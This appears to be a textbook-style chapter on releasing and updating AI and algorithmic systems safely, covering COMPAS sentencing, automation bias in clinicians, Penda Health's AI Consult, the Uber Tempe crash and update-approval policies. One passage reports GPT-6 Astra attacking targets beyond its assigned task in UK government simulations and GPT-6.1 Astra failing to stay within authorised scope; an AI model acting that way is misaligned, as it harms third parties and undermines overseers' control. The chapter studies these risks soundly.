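The error rates can come from the old use if the program performs the same way within each group, but the shares and the harm per error must come from the new one. If the old pictures include none from dawn, the airport has no dawn error rate to put into the formula, however many midday pictures it has. By the 3/n rule, it would need about 300 dawn flocks without a miss to support a limit of one missed flock in 100. If 1% of dawn pictures contain a flock, that means about 30,000 dawn pictures. The airport can collect them in silent mode while staff continue to watch for birds.

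#### Changes in the people

The people involved can change even when the pictures or forms do not. The FAA gives the example of a system that monitors pilots' health and works better for some ethnic groups than others. A good record with one airline's pilots might not hold at another, so the FAA expects the designer to show that the system works for all pilots. Staff who inherit a program may also not know its weak points or check for them, as the engineers who helped build it do.

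Higher stakes also give people reasons to influence the result. Suppose a company uses a model to sort expense claims by subject, and employees describe their lunches honestly because nothing depends on the label. If the company then lets the model approve claims, employees will soon learn which descriptions get paid. The model's earlier accuracy depended on honest descriptions. A manager who has promised savings from the new system may also be slow to look for its mistakes.

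### COMPAS: from managing offenders to sentencing them

The company Northpointe developed COMPAS, a set of risk scores, to help corrections officials manage offenders. The scores estimate how likely a person is to commit another crime, based on their criminal history and answers to a questionnaire. In this original use, a score that was too high might send somebody to extra meetings with a supervising officer or to a treatment programme they didn't need. Wisconsin officials then began including the scores in the reports judges read before sentencing.

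In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered whether this was lawful. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and to driving a car without its owner's consent. His report showed a high risk on all three COMPAS scales, and the judge mentioned the scores when he sentenced Loomis to six years in prison. The judge later said he would have imposed the same sentence without them.

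The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence but barred judges from using the scores to decide whether to imprison somebody or for how long. It also required future reports to carry warnings, including that COMPAS was developed for corrections decisions and not for sentencing, that it relies on data about groups, and that nobody had yet validated it on the state's population.

These warnings cover the right gaps, but judges have to deal with those gaps themselves. The court still allowed judges to consider the scores when deciding whether an offender could live safely under supervision in the community. In a borderline case, that is nearly the same question as whether to send the person to prison, which judges are not supposed to settle with the scores.

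*Machine Bias* (ProPublica, 2016) describes another Wisconsin case, in which COMPAS scores had a clearer effect on the sentence. Paul Zilly had stolen a lawnmower and some tools, and the prosecution and defence had agreed on a year in the county jail. The judge saw his COMPAS scores, rejected the deal and imposed two years in state prison. At a later hearing, Tim Brennan, who had helped create COMPAS, testified that he had not designed it for sentencing. The judge cut the term to 18 months and said he would probably have given that sentence without the scores.

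Brennan also testified that he had wanted to stay away from the courts but had gradually softened, because so many decisions are made there. The scores were already in the files and the next official found them convenient, which is an ordinary way for a use to spread. Nobody had to release a new version, so a safety process that starts only when the software changes would have missed the new use.

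The scores might have predicted new crimes equally well in both settings and still been unsuitable for sentencing. A corrections officer deciding whom to supervise closely needs an estimate of risk. A judge also has to weigh the seriousness of the crime, which a forecast of reoffending does not measure. Errors in supervision are also easier to correct than errors in sentencing, because the officer can revise the plan after meeting the offender a few times, while a prisoner cannot get back the months already served.

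### Releasing a model with some functions withheld

This problem is harder for AI laboratories, because a general-purpose model has no single use to start with. The same model can correct a student's grammar or write deceptive emails. A laboratory can lower the stakes by limiting who can use the model and what it will do.

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes two early attempts to release models in stages. In 2019 OpenAI released GPT-2, a program that writes text, in four sizes over nine months, while it and its partners studied possible harms. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on a hosted service and planned to release the model itself later, but someone leaked it after 12 days. Solaiman concludes that companies can enforce limits more easily when a model stays on their own servers, where they can withdraw access, though users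 may still share passwords or screens. Closed access also makes it harder for outside researchers to look for faults.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in stages. *Path to Astra* (2026) classed it as the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the top level in OpenAI's own safety policy. Selected organisations got access from 3 September, and paying ChatGPT users were to follow within days. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (Axios, 2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber functions. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. OpenAI plans to widen access and loosen these safeguards through a programme called Daybreak.

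Millions of ordinary conversations can reveal a great deal about the public version, including how often it refuses harmless requests, but they are poor evidence about the unrestricted version. The public cannot use the withheld functions, and the small group of testers presumably includes few people who would want to misuse them. OpenAI therefore needs evidence from tests of the looser version before it loosens the safeguards.

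Withholding a function also protects mainly against what people ask a model to do. The UK's AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of Astra in simulation, with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the model attacked targets outside its assigned task in 29.2% of runs without being asked to, compared with 6.3% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures do not measure the public version, which has its filters on. But the newer model was worse in this respect, so its predecessor's record would have been a misleading guide.

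Later in September, OpenAI shelved the planned October public release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). OpenAI was right not to rely on whatever good record GPT-6 Astra had from its few weeks of use.

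The decision still depended on OpenAI's own judgement. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) describes deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable as the hardest step for general-purpose models. Engineers in older fields may be able to look up a threshold in an approved standard, but makers of these models cannot. A company that sets its own threshold can also change it, so the threshold is a weaker safeguard than one fixed by an outside body.

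GPT-6.1's fault also undermines the usual way of starting small. A hospital can confine its dosing program to one drug by leaving every other drug out of the software, but a laboratory that gives a general-purpose model tools and a narrow task relies partly on the model to keep to that task. If the model strays from the task, the laboratory can't count the use as low-stakes until it enforces the limit from outside, by withholding the tools or blocking the actions.

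## Does a human in the loop limit early risk?

A maker can also limit a program from outside by putting a human in the loop, a person who must approve its output or can correct it before it takes effect. This lowers the risk to each patient or passer-by only in proportion to the share of errors the person catches. That share is often lower than planners assume when they prepare a release, partly because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. A hospital that relies on its pharmacists to stop bad doses therefore has to measure what share they stop, just as it measures the program's accuracy.

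### Four jobs for the person

The phrase "human in the loop" can describe four quite different jobs.

| Arrangement | Time the person needs | Information | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decides, with advice from the program | Enough to form a view before reading the advice | The full case, and the kinds of case where the advice is often wrong | To ignore the advice without penalty |
| Approves every output | Enough for each case on the busiest day | The facts the program used and any important ones it lacked | To reject an output, or hold it until somebody resolves the doubt |
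| Handles cases the model declines | Enough to work the case out from the beginning | Everything needed to decide without the model | To make the whole decision |
| Supervises and intervenes | Enough to notice, understand and act before harm occurs, often a few seconds | A continuous view of the surroundings and of what the system is about to do | To override the system at once |

A team can combine these jobs. In the Utah pilot, physicians both approved renewals and took over the cases the system referred to them. One job can also turn into another without anyone deciding it should. A doctor who reads the program's dose first and has two minutes for the patient is in effect approving an output, even if the hospital calls the output advice.

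Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which people deferred more to an AI recommendation when they saw it first. Physicians did so too, especially when they first saw a language model's explanation. A hospital could ask doctors to enter their own dose before the program shows one. This would take a few seconds and give the hospital a record of every disagreement.

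Some decisions happen too fast for a human in the loop to help. Varshney and Alemzadeh point out that a person can take over only when there is enough time. When a decision must be made within milliseconds, the only option is an automatic stop, like the dead man's switch that halts a train when the driver lets go.

### When a model hands a case over

Some models have a reject option, which flags cases they cannot predict reliably so that a person can decide them instead. This method is safe only if it flags the cases the model would get wrong.

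Many models measure their confidence by how far a case lies from the boundary between two answers. Suppose a model chooses between a standard and a high dose using body weight alone, and its developers trained it on patients weighing 50 to 110 kilograms. At 75 kilograms, patients needed either dose equally often, so the model puts its boundary there:

odds that the patient needs the high dose = e^(0.2 × (weight − 75))

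If the hospital has the model decline every case in which it is less than 90% confident, it declines those of patients between 64 and 86 kilograms. This is sensible because the training data contain many patients in that range, and they needed different doses. But for a patient of 180 kilograms, the formula gives odds of more than a billion to one in favour of the high dose, so the model does not decline the case, even though its training data included nobody within 70 kilograms of that weight.

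Varshney and Alemzadeh explain that distance from the boundary is a reasonable guide only where training cases are plentiful, because elsewhere the model relies on its built-in assumptions. They recommend sending any case with a rare combination of features to a person, regardless of the model's confidence. The hospital could do this with a simple rule outside the model that sends the case of any patient over 110 kilograms to a pharmacist.

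The textbook chapter *Safety* describes another possible trigger, in which the system makes small changes to the input and involves a person if the model's answer changes. This could catch a road sign that the model classifies differently when the image is slightly blurred, but the check can take as much computing as several thousand ordinary predictions. The check would also miss the 180-kilogram patient, because the model gives the same answer at 175 and 185 kilograms.

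Neither rule helps with a fact that nobody recorded, such as a herbal remedy that interacts with the drug. Since staff see only the cases the model declines, they never see the mistakes it makes with high confidence. The hospital also needs to check a sample of the cases the model decides itself.

### How much does review reduce risk?

The expected-harm formula treats the share of errors that reviewers miss as fixed, but it may rise as the program improves. Suppose one pharmacist has six hours a day to review a program's doses. With 100 cases, that leaves 3.6 minutes for each. After the program improves, the hospital triples the caseload, and the pharmacist has 72 seconds. Errors also become so rare that the pharmacist stops expecting them. The shares caught in this table are invented, but they show what could happen:

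| Version | Cases per day | Program errors per 1,000 cases | Share caught | Errors reaching patients per 1,000 cases | Errors reaching patients per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 50 | 90% | 5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 100 | 10 | 70% | 3 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 300 | 2 | 30% | 1.4 | 0.42 |

The program becomes 25 times more accurate, but each patient's risk falls by a factor of only 3.6. More errors reach patients each day with version 3 than with version 2. With version 3, the pharmacist notices an error only about once every five or six days.

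Reviewers also overrule correct outputs. If a wrong correction does as much harm as a program error, review helps only when the pharmacist fixes more doses than they spoil. With version 1, review stops helping once the pharmacist wrongly changes one correct dose in 21. With version 3, it stops helping at about one in 1,700, so a pharmacist who wrongly changed one correct dose in 1,000 would make version 3 more dangerous than it would be with no review.

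The hospital's own limit is hard for a reviewer to meet. If the program errs in 1% of cases, as in the earlier example, the pharmacist has to catch 99% of the errors.

### What people do with wrong advice

Experimenters can measure automation bias by showing people advice that the experimenters know is wrong. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 family physicians interviewed simulated patients in 260 difficult cases. An AI assistant listened and suggested diagnoses, but the physicians could see its suggestions only in randomly chosen cases.

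The assistant helped overall. Physicians had the right diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of cases with it and 62.3% without it. When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, physicians who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time, compared with 38.8% for those who could not. The 17-point gap suggests automation bias, but it was not statistically significant, and one of the researchers works for the company that makes the assistant.

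The 38.8% figure means that physicians often make the same mistakes as the model without any influence from it, presumably because some cases mislead both. Littlewood and Strigini found that independently written programs also share mistakes. A hospital that relies on review therefore cannot assume that a reviewer who is right in 90% of all cases will catch 90% of the model's errors.

A preprint from June 2026, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a way to reduce automation bias. Seventy-two physicians trained in using AI assessed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and the researchers had put serious errors into the advice for three of them. One group, chosen at random, also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating of each piece of advice, based on three other language models. That group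 scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the group that saw the advice alone (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The ratings would help less if the other models often made the same mistakes as ChatGPT.

Training alone does not seem to be enough to keep AI errors from affecting physicians' decisions. NEJM Clinician summarises a trial in which 44 physicians took a 20-hour course on AI and then worked through six invented cases. One group could consult error-free ChatGPT advice, and the other could consult advice with serious errors added. About 70% of participants looked at the advice, and the group with the flawed version scored significantly lower.

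AI explanations can make human reviewers less accurate. Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, gave AI explanations to 111 medical students. Misleading explanations reduced the students' accuracy, and correct ones did not significantly improve it compared with no explanation. The students' confidence did not reliably distinguish their right answers from their wrong ones, so asking reviewers how sure they are may not reveal which cases need a second look.

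Experience helps, but not enough. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effect on clinical reasoning, recounts an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues with 27 radiologists and 50 mammograms. The radiologists believed that the suggested ratings came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. This is how often the radiologists rated a mammogram correctly:

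| Radiologists' experience | When the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The ten correct suggestions resemble the good early record that a staged release is meant to produce. If such a record makes reviewers less careful, they will catch fewer errors as the hospital starts to rely on the program more. The experiment didn't measure the size of this effect, because it had no group that saw errors from the start.

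Doctors may not learn from bad results either. Digital Health Insights reports on a July 2026 study in PLOS Digital Health in which an AI wrongly labelled patients as highly or barely sensitive to a treatment for an invented disease. The doctors could see results that contradicted the labels but still tended to trust the AI. A team that relies on users to find faults in an early version therefore can't assume that users will believe the results they see over the AI.

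However, people do not always defer to machines. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, a second reader checked a first reading by either an AI or a person. When the first reading was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high for AI readings as for human ones. The AI-first process was still less accurate overall than the human-first process, at 80.8% against 85.0%, because the AI raised more false alarms at the chosen setting.

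*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined results from 106 experiments in many fields. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than the better of the two alone. Combinations tended to outperform the better partner when that partner was the human and to fall short when it was the AI, as the calculation about spoiled doses would suggest. The losses occurred mainly in decision tasks.

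These averages measure accuracy, not severe harm, so they do not show that a hospital should remove its reviewers. Reviewers who slightly reduce average accuracy could still be worth having if they stopped the tenfold overdoses, but the hospital would need to show that they do.

### Can assistance wear down the skill it relies on?

Reviewers need to be able to recognise the right answer, and they may lose that ability if a program usually supplies it. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four centres in Poland where doctors had begun using AI to find growths in the bowel. In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced the tool and 22.4% afterwards.

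The study compared two periods instead of assigning doctors at random, so differences in patients or workload could explain some of the drop. But a drop of that size among experienced doctors would make review less effective over time. It would also weaken rollback, because a hospital that switches off a faulty program needs staff who can work without it.

A hospital can guard against this by having staff handle some cases unaided and tracking their results. The results would also show how well staff currently do without the program.

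### AI advice in Nairobi's clinics

Some of the best field evidence for human-AI combinations comes from Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses a language model to look for mistakes in the clinician's notes, and the clinician makes every decision. If the tool finds no mistakes, the patient gets the same care as they would have without it.

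*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) describes how Penda developed its clinical decision support tool. In the first version, released in February 2024, clinicians had to click a button to get advice, and they did so in only about 60% of visits. Penda's quality team checked 100 random cases and found no unsafe advice, which helped persuade Penda's leaders to expand the tool.

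In a larger review, however, physicians examined 1,469 records from July to September 2024 and judged the advice actively harmful in 115 cases, or 7.8% (Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues, 2026, *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*). At that rate, a sample of 100 like the one in Penda's audit would have had about a one in 3,000 chance of containing no harmful advice. The two groups of reviewers probably had different standards, or the tool changed between the reviews. Either way, a condition such as "no dangerous output in 100 cases" means little until the team has settled who decides what counts as dangerous.

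Of the 115 harmful recommendations, 67 appeared in the final records, so clinicians kept out only 42%. They may have recognised even fewer, because they left their notes unchanged in 62% of all visits. Ignoring advice at random at that rate would have kept out more harmful recommendations, though some of the 67 may have repeated what the clinician had already written. But the tool also led clinicians to completely remove a risk from their original notes in 118 visits.

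#### Changing the tool during the rollout

Penda's second version, from January 2025, checks the notes automatically. A green tick means no concern. The clinician can choose whether to read a yellow bell but must acknowledge a red alert before continuing.

Testing before release had already led Penda to change when the tool gave advice. Penda first planned to run the check when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory. By then, clinicians had often explained the treatment and found it awkward to change their minds, so Penda moved the check to when they finish each part of the notes. Penda also fixed a fault in which acknowledging one red alert could set off another.

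Other problems appeared only after the release. Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each clinic and treated February 2025 as a month for them to get used to it. Staff who watched clinicians at work found that the tool often responded too late because so many people were using it at once. Engineers cut the average response time to under three seconds. Penda also changed the model's instructions so that it stopped recommending tests the clinics could not do.

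The most important problem was that clinicians ignored the alerts. Penda ran the tool in silent mode for the other half of the clinicians to compare the two groups. At first, 35–40% of visits in both groups ended with an unresolved red alert, so showing the alerts had made almost no difference. Penda then coached clinicians, appointed a respected colleague at each clinic to help, and showed everyone in the AI group how they compared with their peers. The share fell to 20% in that group and stayed at 40% in the other.

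#### Did patients benefit?

Independent physicians who did not know which clinicians had the tool rated a random sample of 5,666 visits. In visits from March to mid-April, they found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group. In the first month, before the coaching, the AI group had 4.3% fewer treatment errors, a difference that could have been due to chance.

The 13% corresponds to one fewer treatment error for every 14 visits. These figures imply that raters found treatment errors in about 57% of ordinary visits and 50% of assisted ones, so most treatment errors remained even with the tool. Two raters who assessed the same visit also agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error.

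The results also call for caution because OpenAI made the underlying model, paid for the study and took part in the analysis. The raters saw only written notes, so a tool that prompts clinicians to write fuller notes could improve the ratings more than it improves care. When Penda phoned patients eight days later, 3.8% in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that was not statistically significant.

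A later randomised trial measured patient outcomes. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult from April to July 2025 and analysed 9,347 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% *lower* with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial is stronger evidence against a large benefit than against a small one.

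The trial gives limited evidence on rare harms. Reviewers attributed none of its 33 serious adverse events to the tool. With no such harms among the 4,693 patients in the AI group, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of about one serious harm per 1,600 patients. Detecting a modest difference in deaths and hospital admissions would have required more than 100,000 patients.

An expert panel also examined 1,000 red alerts and judged about 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of these cases and ignored it in 23.2%. They had the authority to decide whether to follow it, but the panel considered 71.6% of their decisions unjustified. The trial did not offer the extra incentives that had accompanied Penda's earlier improvement.

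Penda shows that a team can safely learn a lot from an early release when the tool only advises. The team changed the tool's timing, speed and instructions while clinicians were using it, and found no case in its safety reports where the advice had actively caused harm. These results don't support letting the same model prescribe by itself, because clinicians stopped some of its harmful advice and it is unclear how many of the remaining errors injured anyone.

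### The death in Tempe

Supervising a system is much harder when the system acts and the person only watches. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with one operator behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board (2019) reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*.

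| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The system detected Herzberg but classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | It changed its classification several times and failed to predict her path |
| 1.2 | It recognised that a collision was imminent, and a programmed one-second delay in braking began |
| 0.2 | The delay ended, and the system sounded an alarm and began to slow down |
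| 0.02 | The operator took the steering wheel |

Uber's software could not classify somebody as a pedestrian unless they were near a crosswalk. Uber had added a one-second delay before hard braking so that the car would not brake for false alarms, and expected the operator to deal with real emergencies. It had also switched off the Volvo's automatic emergency braking while Uber's system was driving. The operator was therefore the main safeguard against errors that Uber knew its system could make.

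The operator had been looking down at a phone for much of the trip and looked up about a second before the impact. The board concluded that an attentive operator could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. It named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and cited Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of its operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. Uber had earlier reduced its crews from two people to one. Its cars had cameras facing the operator, but managers rarely checked the recordings.

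The operator nominally had full authority to brake or steer, but the system gave no warning until 0.2 seconds before the impact. Safety therefore depended on the operator's constant attention during long stretches when the car needed no help. Uber could have kept the second operator, reviewed the recordings each day and left the Volvo's automatic braking on. *Safety* lists independent detection of mistakes and redundancy alongside human oversight because a second mechanism can still work when the person fails.

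### Can oversight itself be tested?

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 such policies and argues that they can do harm because people are mostly unable to provide the oversight they require. In his view, the policies can legitimise a flawed system, because an agency can answer criticism by pointing to the person who makes the final decision. They also shift blame from the people who chose the system to the staff who operate it. The Wisconsin court's warnings about COMPAS are open to this objection, because they left judges to correct for the score's weaknesses.

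Green wants an agency to show that an algorithm is suitable for the decision and that the proposed form of human oversight works, then submit both claims to public review before adopting the system. He does not conclude that agencies should simply remove people from the process.

A hospital can test whether oversight works by planting errors. *Safety* suggests putting wrong predictions into a live system so that the team builds the rest of the system to cope with them. For the blood-thinner program, the hospital could mix invented orders with dangerous doses into the pharmacist's queue. If the pharmacist caught 29 out of 29, the hospital could be 95% confident of a catch rate of at least 90%. Its safety limit requires a catch rate of 99%, and showing that with the same confidence would take 299 planted errors with no misses. With 300 orders a day and one planted error in every 200, the test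 would take about 200 days.

Planted errors may also keep reviewers alert by making mistakes seem less rare. But the software has to block every planted order, even if the pharmacist approves it, or the test could injure a patient. The planted orders also need to resemble the program's real mistakes. A pharmacist who spots every tenfold overdose may still miss a plausible dose that is wrong only because the patient's kidneys are failing.

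The hospital should then replace its original assumption with the result. If pharmacists catch 80% of the planted errors, the program must err in no more than one case in 2,000, rather than one in 100, to stay within the hospital's limit. If the program cannot meet that standard, the hospital has to narrow its use or delay the release.

Testing addresses Green's doubt about whether people can catch an algorithm's mistakes, but not his objection to using a flawed algorithm in the first place. For example, a judge might catch every mistake planted in a COMPAS report and still be wrong to base a sentence on a forecast of reoffending.

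## How can a released model be updated without becoming less safe?

A hospital that has measured how often its program makes errors and how often its pharmacists catch them knows both rates only for the version it tested. An agile team may want to replace that version within weeks. It can do so safely if it compares each new version with all the earlier ones, on data that wasn't used to build it, and checks how staff respond to the change. These checks take time and data, which limits how often the team can update the program.

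### How much evidence survives an update?

Suppose version 1 of the blood-thinner program has dosed 600,000 patients without causing a serious bleed. By the 3/n rule, this record supports an upper limit of one serious bleed per 200,000 patients, half the risk the hospital allows. The team then retrains the model on recent records, which can change the dose for any patient. Unless the team finds out what changed, it knows very little about version 2, and any confidence horizon based on past use starts again from zero.

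The team can keep much of the old evidence by running both versions on the same stored records and counting how often they disagree. Where they give the same dose, version 2 is as safe as version 1. Therefore

harm rate of version 2 ≤ harm rate of version 1 + (share of doses that changed × harm rate among changed doses)

Suppose the update changes one dose in 1,000. Version 1's safety record takes up half of the hospital's limit of one serious bleed per 100,000 doses, so the changed doses have to fit into the other half. They do if fewer than one in 200 of them would cause a serious bleed. To show this, the team needs about 600 changed doses, none of them dangerous. A computer can find that many by running both versions on about 600,000 records, and clinicians then judge only the 600 changed doses.

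With this shortcut, the team relies on two limits that each hold with 95% confidence, so it can be only 90% sure of the total. The update also uses up the hospital's whole limit, so a second update of the same size would exceed it unless version 2 had first built up a long record of its own.

Some updates need less testing. For example, a new rule that sends more patients to a pharmacist doesn't change the program's doses for everyone else. But if an update changes most doses, hardly any of the old record still applies.

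### How small losses add up

Suppose a screening model has a sensitivity of 95%, meaning that it detects 95% of cancers. The team allows each update to be up to one percentage point less sensitive than the previous version, because a small loss may be worth accepting for a faster or cheaper model and because no test can prove that two models are exactly equal. If every update uses the whole allowance, sensitivity falls to 85% after ten updates. The model then misses 15 cancers in 100 instead of 5, even though each update correctly passed its test.

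Drug researchers call this bio-creep, which happens when each new drug only has to be nearly as good as the one before. A team can prevent it by comparing every update with the original model as well as the previous version. With the same one-point allowance, the second update would fail, and sensitivity would stay at 94%.

Tests also make mistakes. If a harmful update has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of 20 harmful updates passes is

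1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64

A team that proposed one such update a month would face those odds in under two years. It could reduce the overall chance to 5% by using tests that each harmful update has only a 0.25% chance of passing, but these stricter tests need more patients.

Suppose the new model is exactly as good as the old one, and the two disagree on 2% of cancers. If the team runs both models on the same patients, it needs about 1,240 patients with cancer to have an 80% chance of showing that the new model is no more than one percentage point worse, or about 2,660 at the stricter level. If one in 100 people screened has cancer, each update requires screening about 124,000 or 266,000 people. A team that works in two-week sprints can build new versions far faster than it can test them to this standard.

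### Approval policies that run by themselves

Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, looked for a rule that a regulator could authorise once and that would then determine whether each update is approved. In a discussion paper that year, the FDA had proposed letting makers follow such rules but had not specified any. Feng and colleagues assume that a maker may propose any change, including a harmful one, and may design it after seeing how earlier proposals performed. They point out that makers have sometimes changed products for commercial reasons, such as extending a patent or making the product harder for competitors to match.

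Their policies apply to software that informs a doctor and that regulators judge on its accuracy. Each accuracy measure *k*, such as sensitivity or specificity (the share of healthy people the model correctly clears), has a margin ε. A new version is acceptable compared with an old one if

m_k(new) ≥ m_k(old) − ε_k for every measure, and m_k(new) > m_k(old) for at least one

This definition lets a model trade a little sensitivity for more specificity, but on its own it doesn't prevent bio-creep. Suppose the margin is five points and a model starts with 80% on both measures. The first update loses 2.5 points of sensitivity and gains 1.25 of specificity. The second gains 1.25 points of sensitivity and loses 2.5 of specificity. Each update is acceptable compared with the version before it, but together they leave the model worse on both measures, at 78.75%.

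The choice of old version to compare with therefore matters a great deal. Feng and colleagues studied two simple policies: Reset, which compares each proposal with the latest approved version, and Baseline, which compares it with the first. They then designed two others that limit the rate of mistakes.

#### Limiting the number of bad approvals

The first, aACP-BAC, limits the bad approval count. A bad approval is one in which the new version is unacceptable compared with *any* version approved earlier. The policy keeps the expected number of bad approvals within a recent window of *W* rounds below a chosen level α:

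E[bad approvals in the last W rounds] ≤ α

It works as follows:

1. The maker proposes a version, and the policy tests it on patient data that arrive afterwards.
2. The policy compares the proposal with every approved version, from the oldest to the newest, and stops at the first comparison the proposal fails. Because of this fixed order, the extra comparisons don't increase the chance of a false approval.
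3. It checks the data at several points as they accumulate, with thresholds strict enough to allow for the repeated looks. A proposal that hasn't passed by a set deadline lapses.
4. Each proposal uses up part of an error budget. The permitted error rates of all the tests in the window must add up to no more than α, and a test's share returns to the budget when it leaves the window.

Feng and colleagues set the error budget α at 0.2 and the window *W* at 15 rounds. If a maker proposed one version per round and spread the budget evenly, each test would have an error rate of a little over 1%. With monthly rounds, the policy would allow on average no more than one bad approval in about six years. An infinite window would give stronger protection, but the budget would eventually run out and the maker could never update again.

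#### Rewarding proven improvements

The second policy, aACP-BABR, lets a maker earn back part of its budget. When an approved version proves superior to the previous benchmark, it becomes the new benchmark, and the policy limits the ratio

E[bad approvals] / E[1 + new benchmarks] ≤ α

A second limit of the same form applies to versions that become benchmarks by mistake. Feng and colleagues put the number of benchmarks in the denominator because a maker could inflate the number of approvals by alternating between two similar models.

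They recommend this policy where the aim is improvement on average and occasional drops are tolerable, so it is poorly suited to a fixed safety criterion. A maker with three new benchmarks in the window could have four times as many bad approvals as a maker with none, and the earlier improvements don't help a patient harmed by a bad approval.

#### What happened in simulation

Feng and colleagues ran each simulation 50 times with a margin of five points. In the table's first scenario, proposals slowly got worse through trades like the one above. In the second, they improved for 15 rounds and then alternated between ten rounds of decline and ten of improvement. In the third, the maker retrained the same model on a growing set of data.

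| Policy | Final sensitivity, declining proposals | Final sensitivity, alternating proposals | Average sensitivity, growing data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the first version | 78.8% | 69.7% | 57.4% |
| Approve everything | No better than guessing | 71.1% | 92.2% |
| Reset: compare with the latest | 71.5% | 80.1% | 84.0% |
| Baseline: compare with the first | 77.9% | 74.9% | 84.5% |
| aACP-BAC | 77.8% | 79.9% | 82.5% |
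| aACP-BABR | 77.7% | 79.9% | 82.5% |

Reset failed in the first scenario because it no longer compared updates with the original model. Baseline failed in the second because, once the model had improved well beyond the original, a version much worse than the current one could still pass. The two error-controlling policies did well in both scenarios.

Their caution lowered sensitivity when the proposals were good. With growing data, approving every update gave an average sensitivity almost ten points higher, since nearly all the updates were improvements. In another simulation, where each proposal was four points better than the current version on both measures, average sensitivity was 79.0% when every proposal was approved and 75.3% under aACP-BAC. Delaying an improvement also harms patients, because more diagnoses are missed in the meantime.

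These results assume that the patients and the data source stay the same. When Feng and colleagues varied the models' ranking over time, aACP-BAC approved versions that looked better only at that moment. Average sensitivity was 68.7%, compared with 71.2% for keeping the first version. They also accept that no automatic policy can control errors forever without blocking many good updates, and suggest that experts do a full review every couple of years.

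A hospital with a fixed criterion needs to check that every update meets it, as well as comparing the update with earlier versions. Even a perfect comparison doesn't establish that a model is safe. Under aACP-BAC, sensitivity could still fall almost five points below that of the best approved version.

### Why test data wear out

Every policy above depends on data that the maker could not have used to shape its proposal. Suppose instead that a team tests 100 versions on the same 1,000 cases, and each version has a true accuracy of 90%. If the versions make their mistakes independently, the best score will be about 92.4% by luck alone. The team releases that version as an improvement, but it is still right only 90% of the time on new patients.

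This can happen even if nobody looks at the test cases, because the team learns something about them from each score, or even each pass or fail.

Feng and colleagues avoid the problem by testing each version only on data collected after the maker proposed it. Those data can then help train later versions. The drawback is the wait for new cases and for the right answers. Their example is a blood test for early cancer, which researchers check against the diagnoses patients receive over the next 30 months. A positive result also makes doctors look harder for cancer, so the version in use influences the diagnoses the team will use to judge the next version.

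Statisticians have developed ways to reuse test data in machine-learning competitions, where many entrants submit models repeatedly. One method, the Ladder, reveals a new score only when it beats the previous best by a set amount, so entrants learn less from each attempt. Feng and colleagues note that such methods can't evaluate an update that needs a measurement missing from the test set. An old test set also can't show how a model performs on data from a scanner the hospital bought last month.

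### When a more accurate model makes the team worse

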